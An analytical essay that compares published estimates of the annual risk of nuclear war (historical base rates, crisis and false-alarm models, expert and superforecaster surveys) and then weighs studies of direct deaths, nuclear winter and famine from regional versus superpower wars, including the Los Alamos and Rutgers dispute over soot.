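The simplest estimate comes from counting past wars. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, which ended in 1945. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez divided that one war by the 74 years since 1945 and got 1.4 per cent a year. The same calculation now gives 1.2 per cent.

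Rodriguez puts little weight on this figure, because in 1945 only the United States had the bomb, so it didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. There have been no nuclear wars in the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949. That record is consistent with any annual probability from almost zero to about 3.8 per cent, at which the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be 5 per cent. There have been no nuclear catastrophes even if 1945 is included, since the two bombs killed far fewer than 10 million people. We also can't tell from a count of zero which rivals are most likely to fight.

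### Models built on crises and false alarms

The risk of a catastrophe can be high even if none has happened yet. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger in those partial failures. Hellman wants analysts to use nuclear near-misses in the same way.

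In 2008 he estimated the risk from one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his reasoning. He looked at three events that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. He used these to estimate that such events occur at a rate of 6 per cent a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that happening at 33 per cent. He judged that a major crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the three figures gives a risk of 0.2 to 1 per cent a year.

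A full-scale war is less likely than the use of one weapon. Hellman put the risk that deterrence fails at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, which he compared to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001 per cent chance of disaster a year. He calls this a lower bound because it counts only wars that start from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. That holds only if his figures for such a crisis are not too high, and the most important of them is a guess about something that has never happened.

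Hellman's later chapter puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year. Some of the judgements behind such figures rest on weak evidence. He suggests a 25 per cent chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired its torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to, although historians dispute that story. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (October 2022), Hellman wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before the invasion of Ukraine and was now playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from 1.1 to 17 per cent. Even at 17 per cent, the chance of getting through three years of the war in Ukraine without a nuclear war would have been 58 per cent, so the absence of a nuclear war since then does not refute him.

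*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more detailed model of how a false alarm could start a war between the United States and Russia. The model uses a fault tree, an engineering diagram showing which failures must coincide before a system breaks down. Barrett and colleagues gave each step from the first alarm to the launch a range of possible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

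Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that in a crisis both countries stop waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack. They add in an appendix that American crisis procedures would treat the loss of a sensor to a presumed attack as itself a sign of attack. The telephone fault that cut off the Greenland radar in 1961 would have been far more dangerous under such a rule.

The model's estimate of the annual probability of inadvertent war between the two countries is 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Over ten years, an annual probability of 0.9 per cent gives an 8.6 per cent chance of war, while the low and high ends of the interval give 0.2 and 52 per cent. There is some reason to doubt the high end, because if the risk had been 7 per cent every year since 1983, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been about 4 per cent.

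The range is so wide because the public evidence is poor. The false-alarm figures are American and cover only 1977 to 1983, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the Soviet and Russian systems work much like the American one. They also include terrorist explosions that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, relying partly on the Lugar survey to estimate how likely those are. The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing alarm will launch.

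The estimated risk also depends heavily on whether a false alarm could start a war in calm times. Barrett and colleagues assume in their main case that it could. In an alternative they call "Safe Calm", leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, so all the risk comes from crises. Nearly all the recorded alarms came in calmer times and ended harmlessly, which fits Safe Calm but does not prove it.

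### The 2024 survey

Surveys ask people for the final probability directly, which avoids having to model each step. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which studies ways to reduce nuclear risk, ran the largest so far. Williams and colleagues recruited specialists by emailing 514 of them and advertising through professional organisations. Specialists needed at least five years' work relevant to nuclear policy, or two years and a graduate degree in the field. Of the 171 who qualified, 110 completed the main questionnaire between March and May 2024, as did 41 superforecasters. A second questionnaire that summer covered policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

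The main question was how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Members of the public answered a shorter version.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Standard deviation | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 18.4 points | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 5.3 points | 0.05% |
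| The public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | 24.9 points | 0.5% |

The experts differed more among themselves than the median expert differed from the median superforecaster. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 18.5 per cent or more, or about 1 per cent a year, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or less, no higher than the median superforecaster's answer.

Participants with high forecasts cited conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decay of arms control. Those with low forecasts noted that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and that leaders want to survive. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities, which they thought unlikely. Participants' general views on deterrence explained surprisingly little of the variation in forecasts. Experts who called deterrence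 fragile tended to give higher forecasts than those who called it robust, but superforecasters showed the opposite pattern, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The survey also provides a check on the false-alarm model. The median expert gave a 1.3 per cent chance that some state would detonate a nuclear weapon by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack. That is about 0.23 per cent a year worldwide, a quarter of the rate in Barrett and colleagues' model for the United States and Russia alone. The median superforecaster gave 0.1 per cent for the same period, which is about a fiftieth of the model's rate when converted to an annual rate. It seems more likely that the model overestimates how often a false alarm would get past every check than that the participants underestimated the danger, given how many of the recorded alarms ended as soon as somebody looked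 at another sensor.

### The shares by rival pair

Participants also divided 100 per cent among the conflicts that might be the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happened by 2045. The average shares were fairly even, according to a summary of the survey by Williams and colleagues. Multiplying each share by the experts' median of 5 per cent gives a rough probability for each conflict.

| Main cause | Share | Rough chance by 2045 | Per year |
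|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 26% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| Korean Peninsula | 20% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| India and Pakistan | 19% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Israel and Iran | 14% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| China and the United States | 13% | 0.65% | 0.03% |
| Others | 8% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Using the superforecasters' median of 1 per cent instead would make every chance five times smaller.

These figures are approximate because they multiply a median risk by average shares. An average share gives equal weight to experts who think a catastrophe very likely and those who think it almost impossible. Suppose three experts put the total risk at 20, 5 and 1 per cent, and Russia and NATO's share of it at 60, 20 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the median risk of 5 per cent by the average share of 30 per cent gives 1.5 per cent for Russia and NATO. But the experts' own figures for that war are 12, 1 and 0.1 per cent, with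 a median of 1 and an average of 4.4. In the real survey, the quartiles alone show that the experts' average forecast was above 6 per cent, so using it instead of the median would raise the figure in every row.

The mix of experts may also have affected the shares. Experts chose a region to answer detailed questions about, and those who chose Korea gave it a median share of 28 per cent, while the rest gave it 20 per cent. The equivalent differences for the other regions were not statistically significant. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15 per cent in Pakistan, but very few came from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. The survey was in English, and most of the experts worked at universities or think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces.

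The survey's answers on conventional fighting suggest a somewhat different ranking. The table gives the median answers for conflicts by 2030. A conflict counted only if it caused at least 500 military deaths in a year, except for an invasion of Taiwan, which had no minimum.

| Conflict by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
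|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| China and the United States | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

Participants thought fighting between Russia and NATO was unlikely but especially dangerous. They thought fighting between India and Pakistan was more likely but would add much less risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would add none.

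The answers on China are hard to reconcile. If an invasion of Taiwan would multiply a 5 per cent risk by 2.3, the risk after an invasion would be 11.5 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance of invasion, futures that include one would account for 2.9 of the 5 percentage points, or more than half. Yet the experts attributed only 13 per cent of the danger to war between China and the United States. The mismatch may be partly because only 36 experts provided the multiplier for Taiwan, and some of them may also have thought an invasion would make other wars more likely. Either way, the 13 per cent may understate how much of the danger is linked to Taiwan.

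### How other forecasts compare

In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 national security specialists about wars over the next 20 years. Dividing the chance of nuclear war by the chance of any war shows roughly how likely they thought each war was to become nuclear.

| Pair | Any war | Nuclear war | Chance that a war turns nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 40% | 9% | 23% |
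| Iran and the United States, Israel or Gulf states | 27% | 6% | 22% |
| Russia and NATO | 21% | 4% | 19% |
| Japan and China | 19% | 2% | 11% |
| North Korea and the United States | 17% | 6% | 35% |
| United States and China | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Russia and China | 7% | 1% | 14% |

Rodriguez gives the PS21 figure for Russia and the West more exactly as 4.7 per cent, or 0.24 per cent a year. The 9 per cent figure for India and Pakistan comes to 0.47 per cent a year.

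In PS21's 2015 survey, nuclear war was about twice as likely between India and Pakistan as between Russia and NATO, but in the 2024 survey India and Pakistan had the smaller share of the risk. The main reason is probably that PS21 asked about any nuclear exchange, and many possible exchanges in South Asia would directly kill fewer people than the 2024 survey's threshold of 10 million. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine also came between the two surveys. PS21 asked separately about a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War, which killed up to about 80 million, and respondents put the chance at 6.8 per cent. PS21 gives the period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another, so the annual chance is either 0.35 or 0.28 per cent.

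Rodriguez combined historical evidence, surveys and forecasts to get about 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. She warns that both figures are "deceptively precise". She had three estimates specific to the United States and Russia:

- 0.9 per cent a year from Barrett and colleagues' model
- 0.24 per cent from PS21
- 0.01 per cent from professional superforecasters, who were looking ahead only to 2021

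The simple average of the estimates is 0.38 per cent, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the false-alarm model. The estimates differ by a factor of 90, and averaging them does not show which is right.

The Open Nuclear Network also published a newer forecast for the United States and China. Hu and colleagues asked 20 specialists and forecasters for the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 and got 1.3 per cent. That is about 0.26 per cent a year over five years, eight times the rough rate from the 2024 shares. The rate is higher partly because Hu and colleagues counted any nuclear use between the two countries, however few people it killed.

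Hu and colleagues' figure is close to the 1 per cent in the 2024 survey, which they found somewhat reassuring. But the two forecasts cover different wars, periods and death tolls, so their similarity is not evidence that either is accurate. The survey's 1 per cent was the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world by 2045.

Their model also limits how much a crisis can raise the risk of nuclear war, because a crisis adds danger only through American nuclear deployments in the region. Even a successful Chinese takeover of Taiwan raises the modelled chance of a nuclear exchange only to 2 per cent. Hu and colleagues say the model leaves out warning failures and attacks on leaders, and they caution against treating its results as standalone estimates.

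A larger forecasting tournament in 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, involved 169 forecasters and covered far deadlier wars. According to Williams and colleagues, its superforecasters gave a median 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10 per cent, or about 800 million people, by 2050. That is 0.06 per cent a year, slightly more than the 0.05 per cent that the 2024 superforecasters gave for 10 million deaths. A war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the smaller threshold should have had the higher probability. Different people answered in different years, but the mismatch shows that even skilled forecasters' estimates of such small probabilities are uncertain by at least a factor of two.

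### Can anyone check these numbers?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 5 per cent likely happen about 5 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters can test this every day, but nuclear wars are too rare for nuclear forecasters to do the same. It would take about 1,500 more years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 per cent a year over the experts' 0.25 per cent by odds of 20 to 1.

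No attack occurred in the decade after the Lugar survey, but that single outcome is weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Someone who had forecast a 1 per cent chance of an attack gave a 99 per cent chance of no attack, while someone who had forecast 20 per cent gave an 80 per cent chance, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.24.

Superforecasters have better track records, but mostly on questions that were settled within one to six months. Rather than wait until 2045 to check the forecasts, Williams and colleagues asked participants to guess the median expert's answers, a skill that sometimes goes with accuracy. The results were mixed. The third of experts who were worst at guessing the median forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 per cent themselves, compared with 2 per cent for the best third, which might mean the most alarmed experts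 were poor judges. But experts who were better at guessing their colleagues' views on events before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

The strongest warning against relying on such figures comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). In 2024 its researchers held three workshops on possible wars between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They gave 36 specialists and forecasters invented crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would pass through up to five further stages:

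1. 100 more deaths
2. a nuclear alert by America's adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. American nuclear use
5. a nuclear attack on an American state

In one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last stage, all-out nuclear war, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis began afresh every second, war would come after an average of 11 seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

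Some of that spread comes from multiplying five probabilities together. A person who gives each step a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000, while a person who gives each 1 per cent gets one in 10 billion. Participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. On average, they gave a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely, yet in every scenario the group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely. Expertise made no visible difference to the estimates.

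The researchers wanted to know whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most likely to escalate, but they found no difference close to statistical significance. Their workshops started with a crisis already under way, so they did not test how often each pair would get into one. Even so, the results are a reason not to read much into Russia and NATO's lead over the other pairs in the 2024 survey. The survey supports the weaker conclusion that specialists do not attribute most of the danger to any single pair.

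The forecasts also predate the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026, the Indian and Pakistani missile strikes of May 2025 and the end of New START. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* presents a later article, which reports the same medians of 5 and 1 per cent from the same survey. Questions that resolve in 2026 and 2030 will provide the first direct test of the participants' accuracy, but most of them concern events such as a limited war or an Iranian bomb, not the catastrophe itself.

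## How much worse would a superpower war be than a regional one?

A war between India and Pakistan or between Russia and NATO could pass the 2024 survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. The Russia-NATO war might kill about as many people as the India-Pakistan war, or a hundred times as many. The difference depends partly on what the weapons hit, but mostly on how much smoke from burning cities rises high enough to stay in the air for years.

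### Deaths from the explosions

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effects of a week-long war in which 150 Pakistani weapons explode over Indian cities and 100 Indian weapons over Pakistani ones. If each weapon is about the size of the Hiroshima bomb (15 kilotons), the explosions and fires kill about 50 million people. At 50 kilotons they kill almost 100 million, and at 100 kilotons about 125 million. For comparison, about 56 million people die each year worldwide from all causes.

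In Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result*, Luisa Rodriguez's central estimate is that a war between the United States and Russia would directly kill roughly 50 million people. The figure rises to about 88 million on more pessimistic assumptions about escalation and attacks on cities.

The estimated death toll from a war between two superpowers with thousands of warheads is no higher than that from a war between two states with a few hundred, because the estimates assume different targets. Toon and colleagues count only the weapons that hit urban areas, while Rodriguez expects the United States and Russia to aim mostly at military targets, many of them far from large cities.

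The comparison is fairer if both wars target cities. Toon and his co-authors have also studied a superpower war in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and some of America's allies. That war would directly kill about 360 million people, nearly three times as many as the South Asian war with weapons of the same size. It uses almost 18 times as many weapons, but deaths don't rise in proportion because South Asian cities are so crowded and each extra weapon tends to hit a less populated place than the one before.

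Both scenarios are extreme. Toon and colleagues assumed that India and Pakistan would each have 250 warheads by 2025, but SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 are 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. In their scenario Pakistan explodes 210 weapons, including battlefield weapons and those used on isolated bases, which is 40 more than SIPRI estimates it has. The superpower war uses 4,400 weapons on cities alone, but the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states have only about 4,000 deployed for all purposes.

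Yields are uncertain too. Based on the devices tested in 1998, outside analysts estimate that India's current weapons yield 12 to 40 kilotons and Pakistan's 5 to 12. The 15-kiloton case is therefore the closest to what the two countries have demonstrated, though either could have built larger weapons since.

A smaller war could still be a catastrophe by the survey's definition. One 15-kiloton weapon over the most crowded part of a Pakistani city could kill about 700,000 people, and 100 such weapons split equally between the two countries would kill about 27 million. A few dozen aimed at the largest cities would therefore probably kill more than 10 million. These totals exclude deaths from radioactive fallout, which would add many more if some weapons exploded at ground level.

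### From burning cities to a colder world

The larger death tolls come from nuclear winter. Toon and colleagues start by estimating how much material would burn. They assume that a 15-kiloton weapon sets fire to 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that the area grows in proportion to the yield. For each person living in that area, they allow 11 tonnes of flammable material, including buildings, furniture, asphalt roofs and petrol. They assume that all of it burns, and that 2 per cent of its weight becomes black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs sunlight. Rain removes a fifth of this as the smoke rises.

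If 20,000 people lived in each square kilometre, as in the part of Hamburg that burned in the Second World War, the burning area would hold 260,000 people and about 2.9 million tonnes of fuel. The fire would produce about 57,000 tonnes of soot, of which 46,000 tonnes would remain after rain washed out the rest. A hundred such fires would put 4.6 million tonnes, or 4.6 teragrams (Tg), of soot into the upper air.

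The smoke's effect on the climate depends on how high it rises, because rain soon washes out smoke that stays low. Toon and colleagues assume that the fires carry the soot to between 9 and 13.5 kilometres, which is still below the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over South Asia. Sunlight then heats the dark soot, which warms the surrounding air and rises with it. Rain removes another 10 to 15 per cent on the way. The rest enters the stratosphere, where there is no rain to bring it down, and winds spread it round the world within weeks.

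Soot can stay in the upper atmosphere for years. In the model, the haze from a superpower war that puts up 150 Tg of soot is still as thick after nine years as the initial haze from 5 Tg. Larger amounts clear a little faster than one might expect because the particles stick together and fall.

The haze then cools the ground. The South Asian war with 250 weapons would produce 16 to 37 Tg of soot, depending on the weapons' yield. According to Toon and colleagues, that would cut the sunlight reaching the surface by 20 to 35 per cent, cool the world by 2 to 5 degrees Celsius and reduce rain and snow by 15 to 30 per cent. The cooling would be worst about three years after the war, and temperatures would take more than a decade to return to normal. At the height of the last ice age, the world was about 3 to 8 degrees colder than before industrialisation, though that cold lasted for thousands of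 years.

With 150 Tg of soot, sunlight would fall by about 75 per cent and the average temperature over land by as much as 18 degrees. Grain-growing regions in the middle latitudes would stay below freezing for several years.

### Lost harvests and famine

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, including Toon, used these climate results in models of crops and fisheries in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022). In the first five years after a 5 Tg war, the world's main crops would provide 7 per cent fewer calories. The loss would be 50 per cent with 47 Tg and about 90 per cent with 150 Tg. Fish catches would fall less, but wild sea fish provide only about half a per cent of the world's calories.

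The table gives their estimates of how many people would have no food by the end of the year after the war. Every row except the last describes a war between India and Pakistan.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
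| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg (superpower war) | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues summarise these results by saying that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The first figure applies only to the two largest simulated wars between India and Pakistan. One of those scenarios assumes 500 weapons, although the two countries own about 360 in total, and both scenarios assume yields that neither country has demonstrated. With 15-kiloton weapons, the estimate is between about 250 million and 900 million deaths.

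The estimates also depend on what governments would do. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat all the stored food in the first year. In the version shown in the table, people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country then gives 1,911 calories a day, the minimum for survival, to as many of its people as it can, and the others get nothing.

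Ending trade would cause a famine even without a war. Xia and colleagues calculate that if trade had stopped in 2010 and harvests had stayed the same, countries could have fed only 94.8 per cent of the world's people. About 350 million people would have gone without food, compared with 255 million after the smallest war. After that war, the world has more food for humans than before, because people eat some of the grain that had fed animals, so the deaths come mainly from the end of trade rather than from the cold.

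Cooperation could also greatly reduce famine after the larger regional wars. If people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. These assumptions are very hopeful, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew plenty of food. Still, governments would have some power to limit the famine after a regional war. After a superpower war with 150 Tg of soot, the food supply would fall by about 77 per cent, and no way of sharing it could feed everyone.

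Xia and colleagues leave out several things that could change the totals in either direction. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people might eat seaweed or other foods that need little light. But farmers would be short of fuel and fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer would expose crops to more ultraviolet light.

A South Asian nuclear war would cause the worst hunger far from the fighting. With 27 Tg of soot, and half of the grain fed to livestock going to people instead, the food supply would fall by 81 per cent in Russia, 60 per cent in China and 33 per cent in the United States. In India it would rise by about 3 per cent, though that figure ignores the destruction caused by the war. Cold does the most harm to farming at high latitudes, where a small drop in temperature can make the season too short for crops to ripen. So if the soot estimates are right,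 Russia and China have as much reason to fear such a war as India's neighbours do.

### One hundred bombs, two answers

Two groups of American scientists have studied the smallest of these wars, in which 50 weapons of 15 kilotons explode in each country, and reached opposite conclusions. In 2014, Michael Mills and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research reported that 5 Tg of soot would cause decades of cooling and severe damage to the ozone layer. Their model combined the chemistry of the atmosphere with the oceans, land and sea ice, according to *Regional nuclear war would have global reach* (2014) from UCAR, the university consortium that runs the centre.

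Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), found that such an exchange would not cause a nuclear winter. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, whereas earlier studies had assumed how high the soot would go. The simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. The effect on global temperatures was small, lasted no more than five years and was greatest in the far north.

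The two groups hardly disagree about how the climate would respond to soot. When Reisner and colleagues simulated putting 5 Tg of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two papers, attributes their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

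The soot totals of 3.7 and 5 Tg are close partly by coincidence. Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the fuel their fires consumed turned into soot, which they described as an upper limit. Toon and colleagues assumed that only 2 per cent did. At that rate, the fires in the Reisner study would have produced less than 0.1 Tg, because there was so little to burn.

The fires were small because Reisner and colleagues placed them where there was little to burn. According to Toon and colleagues, the Los Alamos simulation used a thinly populated area about 8 kilometres from the centre of Atlanta, Georgia, with around 11 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Toon's group estimates roughly ten times as much for the least crowded Pakistani city on its target list. Hamburg had between 120 and 470 kilograms per square metre.

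Fuel helps determine whether a firestorm forms. In a firestorm, many small fires merge, hot air rises in a single column, and strong winds rush in from all sides to feed the fire. Nearly everything in the area burns. Studies of the Second World War suggest that a firestorm requires at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than a square kilometre. In stronger winds, the fire may instead move across the city as a conflagration, as it did in Tokyo. Toon and colleagues think a conflagration could eventually burn as much fuel as a firestorm and also send smoke very high.

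### Robock's objections and the Los Alamos reply

In a 2019 rebuttal with Toon and Charles Bardeen, Alan Robock of Rutgers argued that Reisner and colleagues had used too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release, and stopped the simulation too soon. Reisner and colleagues answered each point in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

They also ran new simulations with more fuel. One, with more than 700 kilograms per square metre, produced a firestorm with air moving at almost 180 metres a second, but they still did not find that much more of the soot reached high altitudes. They argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. Hiroshima was built largely of wood, so it may be a poor guide to how those cities would burn.

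Toon and colleagues have a partial answer. Surveys found that Indian office buildings contain about as much flammable material as British ones, and concrete walls do not stop furniture and fuel tanks from burning. But they admit that falling rubble might bury a fifth or more of a city's fuel, which they left out of their calculations. Their assumption that everything burns is therefore an upper limit too.

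Reisner and colleagues had the stronger argument about wind, because the wind in their simulation was 2.4 metres a second, below the 3.6 at which firestorms become unlikely.

They conceded that clouds need more research. As smoke rises, water vapour in the air condenses into cloud and releases heat, which can push the smoke higher. The clouds also produce rain that washes soot out. A simulation without clouds leaves out one process that would strengthen a nuclear winter and another that would weaken it.

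The weakest part of the Los Alamos case is the length of the simulation, which covered about 40 minutes. Reisner and colleagues maintain that most of the soot able to reach the upper air does so in that time. But a 40-minute simulation would have missed most of the Hiroshima firestorm, which began about 20 minutes after the explosion, took two to three hours to develop fully and lasted until about six hours after the bomb fell.

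Neither group has shown how a modern South Asian city would burn. Reisner and colleagues' first simulation modelled something closer to a suburb, so it is weak evidence about crowded city centres. Toon and colleagues use more realistic amounts of fuel, but they assume that every targeted city burns fiercely and that its smoke rises to at least 9 kilometres. The truth could well lie between their results, with some cities sending up a great deal of soot and others very little.

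### Later plumes and real wildfires

In 2020, a team at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which supports such a middle position. For the same 100 weapons, the team used a weather model to simulate the individual smoke plumes, then put the resulting soot into a climate model.

The Livermore team found that the effect on the climate depended mostly on the amount of fuel. Fires in suburbs had little or no effect, while fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 degrees, ZME Science reported. That is about three times the cooling caused by the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. The team also found that the soot blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier work. A shorter cold spell would still cause several bad harvests, but food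 stocks and emergency measures would have to make up for the lost food for far fewer years.

So even a weapons laboratory's model can produce serious cooling when it simulates a fire in a real city. Differences in fuel explain much of the gap between Los Alamos's results and those of Robock and Toon. This weakens the suspicion that each group's answer reflects its politics, which arises because Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Robock and Toon have campaigned against them.

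Wildfires provide the best real-world evidence of how smoke behaves at high altitude. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia lifted smoke to about 12 kilometres. Over the next two months, as sunlight heated the soot, the smoke climbed above 23 kilometres and spread around the Northern Hemisphere. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 also rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months.

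These fires confirm the theory's claim that sunlight can lift soot into the stratosphere once it has got close, but they do not show how much soot from a burning city would get that far. The Canadian fires put up only about 0.006 Tg, and Toon and colleagues' smallest case for a war with 250 weapons has almost 3,000 times as much. Reisner and colleagues use the same kind of evidence against the theory, pointing out that large forest fires have not noticeably cooled the world. But forests hold much less fuel per square metre than cities, and burning wood makes less soot than burning plastic and oil.

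### Two official reviews

Governments have asked scientists to re-examine the dispute. In 2021 the US Congress ordered a study (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges between major powers, and traced the effects from the first fires through to the economy.

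The committee found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, including how much fuel cities contain, how they burn and how high the smoke goes, and it did not settle the argument. The National Academies recommended that American agencies support projects in which different groups model the same problems and compare results. That would be especially useful because the two sides have often changed the fuel, the fire and the weather all at once. Committee members also urged researchers to study the whole range of possible outcomes and pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study*.

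Congress had limited the study to effects other than fallout, so it covers only part of the harm. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly set up a panel with a wider task. It will examine the climatic, environmental and radiological effects of nuclear war and how they would affect health, farming and the world economy, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

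The panel has 21 experts and first met in September 2025. It consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and met again in Geneva that September. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, said the panel's report would be the fourth UN study of the subject, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). The panel is due to deliver the report to the General Assembly in 2027.

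One of the panel's deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, more than a billion people would still have food. The panel will be more useful if it explains how much soot different city fires would produce than if it only repeats the largest death toll.

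### What each outcome would mean

The comparison between a superpower war and a regional one depends on the answer. For the regional war, the table uses the South Asian scenario with 250 weapons of 15 kilotons each. The famine death figures come from Xia and colleagues and assume that trade stops.

| Assumption | Regional war | Superpower war | Superpower war kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little soot gets high; superpowers hit mostly military targets | 52 million | About 50 million | About the same number |
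| Little soot gets high; superpowers hit cities | 52 million | 360 million | 7 times as many |
| Only the superpower war causes a nuclear winter | 52 million | 5.3 billion | About 100 times as many |
| Both wars cause large-scale cooling | 926 million | 5.3 billion | 6 times as many |

If Reisner and colleagues are right about South Asia, a regional war would be an immense disaster for India and Pakistan but would not starve people on other continents. The explosions alone would still put the war past the survey's threshold, so the dispute over smoke matters mainly for estimating how far the war would exceed it.

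Even if the Los Alamos researchers are right about South Asia, a superpower war could still cause a nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues simulated small weapons, each setting fire to a limited area. Toon and colleagues' rule implies that a 100-kiloton weapon would burn nearly seven times as much area, and the superpowers could use thousands of them. The third row of the table is therefore a serious possibility, and if it is right, a superpower war would be so much worse than a regional one that the two would hardly belong in the same category.

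If Toon and colleagues are right, a regional war could kill more people in countries that took no part in it than in the two that fought. A superpower war would still kill about six times as many people as the regional war, but only about twice as many if India and Pakistan used 500 large weapons. The gap narrows because famine deaths cannot keep growing in proportion to soot. A war that produces 150 Tg of soot produces about three times as much as one that produces 47 Tg, but the smaller war would already leave more than a third of the world's people without food.

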